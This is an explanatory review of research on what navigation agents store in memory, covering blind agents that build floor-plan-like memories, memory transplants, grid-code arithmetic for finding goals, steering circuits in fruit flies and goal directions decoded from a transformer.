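An agent with a camera can see much of its surroundings in each new image, which makes it hard to separate what it remembers from what it sees. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues studied agents without cameras. These agents learn about a particular house only by walking through it and bumping into its walls.

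### Reaching a goal in an unseen house

The agent is a cylinder 20 cm wide that moves through simulated replicas of real houses. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal before 2,000 steps have passed. Its inputs include its position, its heading and the goal's coordinates, so finding the goal direction in its memory would show very little. It receives no information about obstacles, not even a signal when it hits one.

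The network has three LSTM layers of 512 units each, so its memory, made up of hidden states and memory cells, holds 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 houses, using a distributed version of PPO and no auxiliary loss. The agent earned 2.5 points for stopping at the goal. At every other step, it earned the reduction in its shortest walking distance to the goal, in metres, minus 0.001. Because this distance is measured around walls, the reward favoured the shorter way round an obstacle. The researchers tested the agent without rewards on 1,008 episodes in 18 new houses.

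Path efficiency is measured by SPL, or success weighted by path length. For one episode it is

SPL = S × d ÷ max(d, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest route and l is the length of the path taken. An agent that walks 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.625. The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of episodes, with an average SPL of 62.9 percent.

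For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues ran a "Bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets until it gets past. They gave it an advantage by supplying the better direction, left or right, at each wall. It reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46 percent. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, had reached 94.0 percent of its goals with an SPL of 83.0 percent.

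The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, although walking along walls is often slower than crossing open floor. They followed walls because they didn't know the house. When the team trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect shortest paths and didn't follow walls, but it never reached the goal in a new house. That agent had stored one floor plan in its connection weights, whereas an agent trained in hundreds of houses has to gather the layout during the episode.

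### Collisions and old information

A linear classifier predicted from the memory whether the agent's last action had caused a collision, with 98 percent accuracy in unseen houses. Wijmans and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. Those ten units alone gave 96 percent accuracy. Their activity fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps and two for turns.

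The paper compares these figures with 50 percent for random guessing. If collisions happen on fewer than half of the steps, always answering "no collision" would score above 50 percent, so the margin is probably smaller than it looks. The agent still has to compute the collision code itself. It does this by comparing its present position with its previous one, which only its memory holds, and finding that a forward step moved it less than usual.

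To find out how far back the useful contents of the memory go, the team reset the memory to zero at every step and rebuilt it from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, a period in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The linear decoder in ForageWorld could not recover positions beyond 50 to 100 steps, but that experiment measured what a decoder could read rather than what the agent needed.

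Such resets may hurt an agent's performance partly because they are unfamiliar, so the team also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These did better than the original agent under the same limit, but even at 256 steps, the longest limit the team could feasibly train, they fell short of an agent with unlimited memory. The agents rely on information hundreds of steps old, though the figure of 1,000 is less certain.

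### Moving a memory into another agent

Needing old information is compatible with many kinds of memory, from a list of recent turns to a floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues investigated the contents by transplanting the memory of one agent, here called the donor, into another, the recipient:

1. The donor walks from a start S to a goal T in a house that neither agent has seen.
2. The researchers copy the donor's final hidden state and memory cells.
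3. They place the recipient at S, facing the way the donor faced when it arrived at T, and use the copy as the recipient's initial memory. Both agents use the same coordinate system.
4. The recipient walks to T with the usual inputs, updating the transplanted memory as it goes.

The recipient has the same architecture as the donor but its own weights, which the team trained by reward to use donors' memories. No error signal passed back to the donor, so only the donor's own navigation had shaped its memory.

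Recipients reached an SPL of 85.0 percent, compared with the donors' 62.9. Not all of that difference comes from the memory, because the team dropped episodes in which the donor never reached the goal, since there was no completed journey to repeat. Dropping them would by itself raise the donors' SPL to 62.9 ÷ 0.951, or about 66 percent.

Two control groups give a fairer comparison. One started with an empty memory, and the other with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers moved along the donor's path. The untrained memory was no more useful than the empty one. Recipients with a trained donor's memory beat both groups by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success, so the gain from what the donor learned about the house is closer to 13 points of SPL than to 22. The paper also compares the recipients with sighted agents and suggests that the memories are as valuable as vision,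 but the sighted agents had no failed episodes removed in advance.

The team also sent recipients from T back to S, and the recipients did equally well within the margin of error. The memory is therefore unlikely to be a simple list of the donor's actions, since the recipient would have to run the list backwards and swap every left with a right.

Much of the gain came from leaving out detours. The donor made at least one rough loop out and back in 62 percent of the 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand. These loops averaged 101 steps and 8.2 metres. To measure how many of them the recipient skipped, the researchers took the average distance from points on the donor's path to the nearest point on the recipient's path, then subtracted the same average measured from the recipient's path to the donor's. A dead end that only the donor entered increases the first average but not the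 second. The difference was 0.52 metres for recipients with a trained memory and 0.21 to 0.23 metres for the controls.

Recipients sometimes crossed floor the donor had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally across a room where the donor had followed two walls. In episodes where the donor was less efficient than average, the recipient's mean distance from the nearest point on the donor's path was 0.32 metres, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. These distances are weaker evidence, because any two walks through a house differ somewhat and the paper gives no such distances for the controls.

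In another test, the recipients no longer had their position and heading. They were trained with an extra reward for turning toward the shortest route, and they could still often complete journeys of up to 5 metres.

Like a decoder, a recipient can show that the donor's memory contains usable information about the house, but not that the donor used it to choose its actions. The limited-memory experiment shows that the donor used old information, but not which information. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, came closer to linking specific information in memory to its use. They trained a recurrent agent in randomly generated mazes using only sparse rewards, and found the combinations of units whose activity correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's path. Disturbing those combinations made navigation much worse,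 but a disturbance that large could damage several things the agent needs, not only its information about the maze's layout.

Wijmans and colleagues call the contents of the memory a map in the limited sense of any representation of space that makes things like shortcuts possible. They don't claim to have found a cognitive map as O'Keefe and Nadel defined it in 1978. That definition requires the agent to reach a goal without being told its starting position, and the agents in Wijmans and colleagues' study receive their position at every step.

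### Drawing the floor plan

Floor plans decoded from the same memories overlapped the true ones by 32.5 percent of their combined area, compared with 12.5 percent for an untrained network. Wijmans and colleagues tested this on 5,000 episodes in new houses. Each plan is a grid of 96 × 96 cells, and they scored only the cells within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited. If the predicted and true plans are the same size, these overlaps mean that about 49 percent of the predicted floor is correct, compared with about 22 percent for the untrained network.

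These maps are rough, and because the scoring covered only the area near the path, a decoder could do reasonably well by recovering the path and widening it into a corridor. That would still require a decodable record of the path, which the untrained network didn't provide even though the researchers moved it along the same route. The transplant is better evidence of useful spatial knowledge, because the recipients had to act on the memory to score.

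### Detours that drop out of memory

Other decoders estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. Their average error for positions 100 steps back was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory from a different episode. They were less accurate on detours, and a related decoder that marked every visited place on a floor plan was also less confident there than along the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what matters for reaching its goal.

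Part of this effect could come from the decoder. When a memory is ambiguous, a decoder trained to minimise its error predicts typical paths, which do not include loops into dead ends. The recipients tended to skip the donor's detours, which is consistent with forgetting, but also with a memory that kept the dead end and marked it as blocked. A more direct test of whether the goal decides what stays in memory would be to lead an agent along the same path under two different goals and compare what a decoder recovers afterwards.

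If the memory is selective in this way, failing to decode something from it doesn't show that the agent never registered it. The agent's collisions can be decoded almost perfectly just after they happen, so it evidently registers the walls it hits, but a few hundred steps later the location of a collision may no longer be decodable. Suppose an agent passes a spot that later becomes its goal, and a decoder can't find the spot in memory when the agent needs it. The agent may never have registered the spot, or it may have registered it and then discarded it because it was irrelevant to the goal at the time. Decoding the memory repeatedly from the moment the agent passes the spot would distinguish the two.

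Decoders for future positions were less successful. They beat chance at 10 steps ahead, but at longer ranges they made large errors whenever the agent was about to double back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for arriving quickly wouldn't enter a dead end if it knew it would have to turn around. Its memory therefore can't contain a plan to backtrack before the agent discovers it needs to.

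### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues also trained the floor-plan decoder on the memory of an agent with a depth camera. Whether this memory gave a better floor plan than an untrained network's depended on the measure. Overlap with the true plan was 40.1 percent for the trained agent and 42.9 percent for the untrained network. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on floor cells and on all other cells, was 61.8 percent for the trained agent and 53.1 percent for the untrained network.

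The two scores can disagree because overlap can stay fairly high when a decoder marks too much as floor. If 40 of 100 cells are floor and the decoder marks all 100, the overlap is 40 percent, but the balanced accuracy is 50 percent, which is chance level. The untrained network's scores are fairly close to that pattern. Balanced accuracy is probably the better measure here, and it suggests that the sighted agent's memory contains some information about the layout. Wijmans and colleagues regard the evidence as inconclusive. They couldn't use the transplant to settle the question, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, so a recipient has little room to improve.

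Training may produce a map only when the agent has no easier solution. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning with a Mole* how sight could provide one. Suppose an agent is about to walk into a table it saw ten steps ago. It can learn to avoid the table by remembering it or by looking at it now. Looking requires no storage, and training only has to correct the current step. Learning to remember is harder because the correction must pass back through ten steps of the recurrent network and weakens on the way. Training therefore tends to favour looking, and the network discards the table's position as soon as it has used it.

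Bono and colleagues' remedy was to remove sight for part of the training. At points along the main agent's route, a blind helper received the main agent's memory and had to reach places 3 to 5 metres away. The team trained the helper to imitate shortest paths and also used its errors to train the network that wrote the memory. They then decoded floor plans from the memories and checked whether each plan contained routes to reachable places. An agent trained with PPO alone gave more accurate plans, with an overlap of 31.0 percent against 19.8 percent with the helper. But its plans contained routes to only 37.9 percent of the reachable places, against 66.5 percent with the helper. A plan with too few walls would also contain many routes, so the team compared route lengths on the decoded and true plans, and the helper-trained memory again did better.

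A decoded floor plan can look more accurate and still be less useful, because one wrongly filled doorway hardly changes the overlap but cuts off a whole room. The sighted agent's low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence of whether its memory could guide a route.

Dwivedi and colleagues had already looked for other kinds of information in sighted agents with GRU memories, in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022). In an agent that searched for a particular object, they could decode whether the space ahead was reachable, whether the target was in view and which places the agent had visited. Only the record of visited places clearly requires memory, because the current image can supply the other two. In agents sent to a set of coordinates, even untrained networks predicted which space was reachable, so that code did not come from learning to navigate. Collisions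 were hard to decode, unlike in the blind agents, which have more need to keep track of them because they cannot see walls.

### Wiping a robot's memory

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a physical robot over 262 episodes. They trained its network in simulation with PPO, then let it drive through a real office building. The robot received colour images, a ring of distance readings, two estimates of its own position and the goal's coordinates relative to the start. An auxiliary loss trained its GRU memory to predict where the goal was relative to the robot, so reward alone didn't produce that part of the memory.

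The team tested how much the robot depended on its memory by resetting that memory to zero at regular intervals. After each reset, they restated the goal relative to the robot's new position, so the robot lost its record of the surroundings but not the goal.

| Memory wiped | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Only within 2 metres of the goal | 100% | 63.3% |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
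| Also every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |

According to Janny and colleagues, a robot whose memory is wiped often forgets which parts of the building it has explored and gets stuck. The drop in success is evidence that the memory is useful, but the samples are small. Judging by the percentages, each wipe interval was probably tested on about 20 episodes, so a single episode would account for 5 points. Elsewhere in the paper, the same agent without periodic wipes succeeded in 92.5 percent of 80 real episodes. Even with only three seconds of memory, about nine decisions, the robot usually arrived, whereas the blind agents almost never succeeded without memory. Never wiping the memory did the most harm, apparently because the robot misjudged the last metre and stopped too soon when the goal's coordinates still referred to a distant starting point.

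A decoder could also draw a map of the 3 × 3 metres around the robot from its memory, and the map matched the building well, even around doors and glass walls. The largest errors were in the area the distance sensors don't cover. A memory that combined earlier views could fill in some of this area, so these errors suggest that much of the decoded map reflects what the robot is sensing at that moment. The robot also failed every time on one journey where the walkable route was much longer than the straight line. Janny and colleagues attribute this failure to poor long-term planning.

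This and the results of Dwivedi and colleagues support only part of what was found in blind agents. Sighted agents keep some record of where they have been, and it helps them, but there is little evidence that they keep a lasting floor plan.

### Why camera views are harder to store

Sight may reduce how much an agent needs to remember, but it also makes places harder to store. The blind agent receives its position in coordinates fixed to its starting point, so a wall it hits at (3,4) stays at (3,4) for the whole episode. A camera shows where a wall is relative to the agent's body. If a pillar is 2 metres ahead and the agent turns 90 degrees left, the pillar is then 2 metres to its right. A memory that stores places as the camera shows them must update all of them whenever the agent turns.

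*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately from navigation. A simulated robot moved at random and observed landmarks, each with a position relative to its body and one of two labels. The network also received the robot's exact movement at every step. At the end, the network had to output each landmark's label and its position relative to the robot's final position. LSTMs got all the labels right but gave inaccurate positions, especially for the landmarks seen earliest. GRUs and two newer kinds of sequence model had the same weakness.

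To rotate a stored position by a new angle, a network has to multiply one by the other. An LSTM or GRU computes new candidate values by adding weighted inputs to weighted memory, which makes such products difficult to learn. Yang and colleagues multiplied that sum by a second function of the input. The modified network placed landmarks accurately, and in a robot trained by reinforcement learning it improved long-range navigation by 23.5 percent over standard recurrent networks. They also argue that the map-like memories of blind agents don't carry over to camera input. They wrongly describe those agents as having contact sensors, but the difference between the blind agents' input and camera input supports their point.

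Designers can also build spatial structure into an agent's memory. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) describes a legged robot whose learned memory is laid out to match the geometry of its environment and replaces a conventional floor map during exploration. The robot learns where to go next and how to walk together. Finding a map-like arrangement in its memory would mostly confirm the design, whereas the blind agents had to learn their record of a house in a network with no spatial layout.

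## Computing the direction to a remembered goal

An agent that remembers where a goal is must still work out which way to go. If it stores its own position and the goal's as coordinates, it can subtract its position from the goal's. Subtraction with a grid code also takes only simple arithmetic, even though each unit is active at many places. Banino and colleagues built an agent that had the chance to learn this subtraction.

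### Subtracting one grid code from another

In a simple example, an agent moves along a straight track marked off in steps, and it has three modules of grid-like units whose activity repeats every 3, 4 and 5 steps. Each module indicates how far the agent is into the current repeat, but not how many repeats it has passed. This distance is the remainder after dividing the agent's position by the module's period. The agent is at position 7 and the goal is at position 22.

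| | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, position 22 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent, position 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Goal minus agent | 0 | −1, or 3 | 0 |

The −1 becomes 3 because, in a module that repeats every 4 steps, one step back is equivalent to three steps forward. The difference (0,3,0) means the displacement is a multiple of both 3 and 5 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The only such number below 60 is 15, which equals 22 − 7.

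For the return trip the difference is (0,1,0), which corresponds to 45. The code repeats every 60 steps, so it is the same for 45 steps forward and 15 steps back. A decoder needs a rule for choosing between them. Taking the shorter way is one such rule, but it only works for displacements of less than 30 steps in either direction.

Burak, Brookings and Fiete pointed out in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system* (2006) that the grid cells of rats resemble a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. In their example, grid periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 serve as those numbers and can distinguish 1,007,760 positions. The system also makes arithmetic easy, because each grid module can add or subtract without information from the others. In decimal notation, digits depend on each other through carrying,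 so adding 1 to 999 changes every digit and creates a new one.

Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, worked out how a brain could use this to find a goal. In one of their examples the periods are 50, 30 and 20 cm and the goal is 75 cm away. Each module's difference is compatible with a list of distances:

- 50 cm module: 25, **75**, 125, …
- 30 cm module: 15, 45, **75**, …
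- 20 cm module: 15, 35, 55, **75**, …

The shortest distance that appears on all three lists is 75 cm, longer than any of the periods. On a floor, the same calculation along two of the lattice's axes gives a two-dimensional displacement.

Bush and colleagues describe several circuits that could compute the direction to a remembered goal. Some decode the present and goal locations separately and then subtract, while others have cells that respond directly to a particular set of differences between the two. Another circuit starts with the code for the present location and shifts it steadily in one direction until it matches the goal's code, so distant goals take longer to find. They also note that cells active in parallel bands could replace grid cells, since a band pattern gives a remainder along one direction. A network whose band-like units do the path integration could therefore do vector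 arithmetic even without its grid-like units.

### Range and noise

The code on the track repeats every 60 steps, so a goal 75 steps away has the same code as one 15 steps away. When a code's periods are whole numbers, its range is the least common multiple of those periods, as *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* sets out. The range equals the product of the periods only if no two share a factor greater than 1. Replacing the period of 5 with one of 6 would cut the range from 60 steps to 12. Bush and colleagues' three modules have a range of 300 cm.

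Noise in one module can cause a much larger error than a slight misjudgement of position that affects every module equally. If only the first module is off by one, the difference (0,3,0) becomes (1,3,0), which corresponds to 55, or 5 steps backward, and the agent would set off in the wrong direction. If all three modules are off by one in the same direction, the difference becomes (1,0,1), which corresponds to 16, and the agent would miss by only one step.

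Using only part of the range gives some protection against errors. Any two displacements between 0 and 11 steps differ in at least two of the three remainders, so a single wrong remainder produces a combination that matches no displacement in that range. *On the organization of grid and place cells* (2017) describes this separation as the minimum distance between the codes for any two places. A larger minimum distance lets a code tolerate more noise, but the distance shrinks as the code represents more locations per neuron.

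Burak and colleagues estimated the range under noise by assuming each module can distinguish only five phases. Twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 cm could then cover an area of about 2 km by 2 km at a resolution of 6 cm. In their simulations, the range fell as a power of the phase uncertainty, with a fitted exponent of about 9.7, so doubling the uncertainty would cut the range by a factor of roughly 800. An arena 2.5 metres wide needs only a tiny part of the range, which leaves a large margin for error.

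*Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) shows that simple operations on long vectors can add and multiply values stored as remainders, even with noise. Patterns of neural activity are therefore suited to this arithmetic, but training may not lead a network to use it.

Place codes seem less suited to finding a distant goal. An animal could compare the place cells active now with those active at the goal, and move to increase the overlap. But as Bush and colleagues point out, two locations farther apart than the widest place field have no active cells in common, so the comparison gives no direction. A circuit could instead learn where each cell's field lies and subtract the two positions, but it would have to relearn the fields' locations in every new environment, because animals' place fields rearrange. Rats face this relearning problem, but simulated agents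 may not, because a programmer can keep their place fields fixed.

### A stored goal code in a reward-trained agent

In the agent that Banino and colleagues described in 2018, the policy LSTM, which chooses the actions, receives two codes of the same kind. One is the current activity of the grid network's linear layer, which came from supervised training on position and heading. The other, the goal code, is that layer's activity saved when the agent last reached the goal, or all zeros if the agent hasn't yet found it. The policy LSTM learned from reward alone how to use both codes.

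The agent therefore didn't have to decide that the goal was worth remembering, or hold it in its own memory. The designers had taken care of both, which left the agent to learn how to get from the two codes to an action.

It performed well. The table gives each agent's average score per episode, with 10 points for each arrival at the goal. The place-cell agent received the true activity of simulated place and head-direction cells for both its present location and the goal. The A3C agent had neither a grid network nor a stored goal.

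| Environment | Grid agent | Place-cell agent | A3C agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square arena, hidden goal | 289 | 238 | 112 | |
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Several rooms with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger version with changing doors | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | |

In the mazes with several rooms, a visible object marked the goal, and the layout changed with every episode. In the version with doors, some opened and others closed each time the agent reached the goal, so the best route kept changing. The grid agent's advantage over the place-cell agent was greatest in this version. The agents were tested in the larger version without further training, in episodes of 210 seconds instead of 90. The grid agent's score of 366.5 points there is about 157 per 90 seconds, lower than in the standard maze, where distances were shorter.

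The human score is a rough benchmark. It comes from a professional player who had 10 practice episodes in each environment and then played 20, while the agents trained for a billion simulator steps, or about 185,000 episodes. Banino and colleagues also note this difference, and add that the player had a lifetime of navigation experience.

The comparison with A3C mostly shows the value of the extra inputs and training. The place-cell agent is a closer match to the grid agent, since it had better information about its position than the grid agent did. Its place fields were in the same locations in every episode, so it could have learned to convert place-cell activity into coordinates and subtract its position from the goal's. The limited overlap between place codes can't fully explain its lower score, because Banino and colleagues also tried much wider fields, which overlap over longer distances,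 and those agents scored even lower.

Another control agent had the same grid network, but its policy LSTM received the network's final outputs (predictions of place and head-direction activity) instead of the linear layer's activity. It did substantially worse than the grid agent. Both agents estimated their position in the same way, so the form in which the policy receives the estimate seems to matter. The linear layer's advantage need not come from a triangular lattice, however. In the agent used for lesions, 174 of the layer's 256 units had several fields but failed the test for grid-like units, so Banino and colleagues' term "goal grid code" describes only a minority of the units in the code.

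### Shortcuts

If an agent can compute the direction to its goal, it should be able to use a passage it has never taken before. Banino and colleagues tested this in two mazes.

The first is a straightened version of a maze that the psychologist Edward Tolman used with rats. Five parallel corridors separate the start from the goal, and at first only the door at one end of the row is open. Once the agent reaches the goal, all the doors open and the simulator returns it to the same start, facing the same way. The grid agent then mostly chose the doors that led more directly to the goal. It scored 124.1 points on average, compared with 60.9 for the place-cell agent and 59.7 for A3C.

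The agents had trained in the rooms with changing doors, where trying a newly opened door on the goal's side often helped. They had therefore already learned to look for shortcuts, although this particular one was new. The place-cell agent had the same training but didn't reliably take the shortcut, so the training wasn't enough by itself.

In the other maze, the agents trained with the corridors nearest the goal shut at both ends, so they could neither enter them nor see inside. When all the corridors were opened for the test, the grid agent took the short one and the others kept to the longer route they had learned. This is stronger evidence that the grid agent used the goal's direction, because it and the place-cell agent had done about equally well in training. It doesn't show how the grid agent calculated that direction, since an agent that had converted both codes into ordinary coordinates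 would take the same shortcut as one that compared remainders.

### Distance and direction in the policy LSTM

Banino and colleagues looked for the result of the subtraction in the policy LSTM. They tested their decoders in 200 episodes, shortly after the simulator moved the agent from the goal to a new start. At that point the agent has the goal code and a reasonable estimate of its position, but it hasn't yet learned a route.

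In the square arena, linear decoders recovered distance and allocentric direction to the goal better from the grid agent than from the place-cell agent. The correlation between decoded and true values was higher by 0.17 for distance (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.24) and by 0.22 for direction (0.18 to 0.26). In the rooms without doors, the grid agent's correlations were higher than the place-cell agent's by 0.44 for distance and 0.52 for direction, and higher than A3C's by 0.57 and 0.66.

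A linear decoder could have produced much of the direction result by subtracting two stored positions, so the distance result is better evidence that the LSTM itself had combined the two codes. But the critic takes its input from the same LSTM, and when Banino and colleagues mapped the critic's value estimates over the larger maze, the estimates followed the straight-line distance to the goal. A distance code could therefore support these estimates without helping the agent choose a turn.

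To connect the codes to behaviour, Banino and colleagues compared the decoding error in each episode with how accurately the agent headed for the goal over the next several steps. The supplement gives correlations of 0.22 for distance (95 percent interval −0.32 to −0.09) and 0.22 for direction (−0.38 to −0.15). Both intervals are entirely negative, so the correlations are probably missing their minus signs. Negative correlations would also make sense because larger decoding errors should go with less accurate homing, which is how Banino and colleagues interpret the result.

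Even with the sign corrected, a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in homing accuracy. The correlation could also have a common cause. If the grid network's estimate of the agent's position is wrong, the decoded distance and direction will be wrong too, and the agent will head the wrong way whether or not the policy uses those quantities.

### Withholding and damaging the goal code

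When Banino and colleagues replaced the agent's goal code with the code for another place, the agent went there instead. They also trained an agent that never received a goal code. It scored 123.2 points in the square arena, slightly more than A3C's 112.1 and less than half of the full agent's 289.

This agent still had its current grid code, and in principle its LSTM could have learned to store that code on reaching the goal, but it evidently learned little of this. The training schedule may be part of the reason. A score of 123 means about 12 arrivals in 1,350 decisions, or one every 110, while training passed errors back through only 100 steps. The network would therefore seldom have had the chance to link what it stored at one arrival with the reward at the next. The result shows that the stored goal code was essential to this design, but a recurrent agent can remember a goal by itself,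 as Mirowski and colleagues' LSTM agents did in their I-shaped maze.

The last experiment tested whether the grid-like units in the goal code were especially important. An agent trained only on the complete code might have failed when any part was missing, so the team silenced a random 20 percent of the code's units during training, changing the selection every 100 steps. They then took the best agent and silenced a quarter of the units in three different ways, for 100 episodes each.

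| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 25 percent with the highest gridness scores | 126.1 |
| A random 25 percent, sparing strong heading units | 152.5 |
| The same number of units with several fields but low gridness | 151.7 |

Silencing the most grid-like units left the agent's score about 17 percent lower than silencing units at random did, a modest effect of 0.38 standard deviations. It also lowered the decoding accuracy for distance, from a correlation of 0.45 to 0.38. Banino and colleagues attribute the modest drop in score to the training, which gave the network a chance to become robust to missing units. Animals with brain lesions usually have no such preparation.

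That explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any small effect. The difference between the lesions may instead be small only because scores could hardly fall further. The 126.1 points are close to the 123.2 earned by the agent that never had a goal code. If an agent can earn roughly that much without knowing where the goal is, the damaged code was nearly useless. However, the two agents trained differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

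The third row matters most for the claim about grids. Units with several irregular fields also carry information about position, but losing them hurt performance less than losing units with high gridness scores. This difference could come from a property related to gridness, such as how consistently the units respond to the same place, rather than from the lattice itself.

### From a compass bearing to a turn

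To turn the right way, Banino and colleagues' agent also had to combine the goal's direction with its own heading. The policy LSTM must have done this, because only a single linear layer connects it to the actor, and a linear layer can't compute a correct turn in which the effect of the goal's direction depends on the heading. Banino and colleagues decoded only the allocentric direction, so their results don't show how the LSTM combined the two.

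In fruit flies, researchers have traced this step from cell to cell. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, held flies in place on a floating ball in front of a bright bar that moved as they turned, like a distant landmark. Under these conditions a fly often picks an arbitrary direction and walks that way for hundreds of body lengths. Three groups of cells carry the signals involved:

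- **Heading.** The activity of EPG cells forms a single bump, whose position in the brain shifts as the fly turns.
- **Goal direction.** FC2 cells have a similar bump, whose position corresponds to the direction the fly is trying to keep.
- **Steering.** PFL3 cells receive both signals and send their output to the left or right side of the brain, where it drives turning.

A fly's heading and goal direction are the same while it walks straight, so Mussells Pires and colleagues separated them by making the bar jump 90 degrees. The heading bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the goal bump stayed in place on average. They analysed only trials in which the fly then turned back to its old course, because in other trials its goal might have changed.

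They also moved the goal bump directly by using a laser to activate FC2 cells in one of two places. The headings the flies adopted for the two places were 166 degrees apart on average, close to the roughly 180 degrees predicted from the cells' positions. Goal cells can therefore set the fly's course.

Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, explain how the steering cells make the comparison. Treat heading and goal direction as arrows of length 1. The circuit makes one copy of the heading arrow turned 67.5 degrees to the right and another turned 67.5 degrees to the left, and adds the goal arrow to each. If the right-hand sum is longer, the fly turns right. A further group, the PFL2 cells, uses a copy of the heading arrow turned by 180 degrees. For the goal at 53 degrees from the earlier example, the lengths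 are:

| Direction the fly faces | Right copy plus goal | Left copy plus goal | Reversed copy plus goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with the goal 37 degrees to the right | 1.93 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Toward the goal | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |
| Directly away from the goal | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2 |

A fly facing north turns right until the two sums are equal. The sums are also equal when the fly faces directly away from the goal, so the right and left copies alone would give no signal to turn. PFL2 cells are most active at that heading. When Westeinde and colleagues stimulated them, flies turned faster, often in an unpredictable direction, and stopped walking forward. PFL2 cells don't need to indicate left or right, because any turn away from that heading unbalances the other two sums.

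Real steering cells add their two inputs and pass the sum through a curve. Mussells Pires and colleagues describe the firing rate of one cell as

f(cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀))

where H is the fly's heading, G is the goal direction, H₀ and G₀ are the cell's preferred values, d is the relative strength of the goal input and f is the curve. The formula fits the recorded averages closely (R² = 0.95). The curve is what makes the comparison possible. If f were a square, for instance, then (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², and the middle term multiplies heading by goal direction. This is one way around the difficulty with learning products that Yang and colleagues found in LSTMs and GRUs.

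Blocking part of the circuit also had a small effect in flies. Mussells Pires and colleagues used wind to teach flies six directions in turn, then tested them with the wind off. Flies with about 10 of their 24 PFL3 cells blocked kept to between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer directions than controls. A simulation of the circuit predicts a loss of about that size when 7 to 17 cells are missing. Banino and colleagues had no comparable prediction for their lesions, which makes their small effect harder to interpret.

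When the same team blocked the heading cells, flies still walked into the wind while it blew but couldn't keep the direction afterwards. Like a fly in the wind, an agent that can see its goal can steer by the cue alone.

The fly circuit also separates the direction of a goal from how strongly the fly pursues it. Flies corrected their course after some jumps of the bar and ignored others. Westeinde and colleagues found that the steering cells' voltage changed more when flies that had been holding a steady course corrected for a jump than when wandering flies ignored one. They suggest that the brain scales the inputs to these cells up or down, so a fly could remember a goal direction but hardly act on it for a time. The FC2 bump may not be the memory itself. Mussells Pires and colleagues saw it drift when the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, and suggest that the connections into the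 FC2 cells could store the goal.

These flies were keeping to a direction rather than returning to a place, so the experiments did not involve subtracting one position from another. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* describes a model that starts with this subtraction. It compares the grid code for the current location with the grid code for a destination to produce an allocentric direction of travel. The destination can be temporary, such as a gap in a wall, and can change as the agent moves, so a direction decoded from such a model might point to the next stop rather than the final goal.

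### Goal angles in a transformer

The agents so far either received a stored goal code from their program or, in the flies' case, had specialised brain cells. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) found a goal direction in a network with neither. Their network was a transformer, which takes in a whole sequence of items, called tokens, and passes no hidden state from step to step. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw information from others.

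The environment was a grid of 5 × 5 squares. The network received a record of a random walk, with one token for each move giving the square the agent left, its action, the square it reached and any reward. The last token, the query, contained only the agent's current square, and the network had to output the best next action. Each square was represented by a list of ten random numbers rather than coordinates, though neighbouring squares had similar lists. The lists and the reward's location changed from one environment to the next, so the network had to work out the layout and the goal from the record, with its weights frozen.

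Fang and Rajan trained the model with supervised learning, on the correct action for each query. This feedback is much more informative than reward, so the model's goal code isn't evidence of what reward alone produces. In new environments, the model usually did almost as well as possible after a single reward in the record. If the record contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the model took a shortcut in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random choices.

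Linear decoders tested on new environments recovered the agent's position from the second of the network's three layers with an error of less than one square. They also accurately recovered the angle from the agent to the goal. The tokens for past moves encoded their own positions and angles to the goal too, so the network had added calculated results to its record of events.

A decoder could get some of the goal angle from the action the network is about to choose. Suppose an agent in an open grid picks at random between the two moves that bring it closer to the goal. If goals are spread evenly in all directions, the eastward component of the move has a correlation of 0.64 with the cosine of the goal angle. A decoder given only the upcoming move would therefore do fairly well, and comparing it with one trained on the network's activity would show how much more information about the angle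 the network contains.

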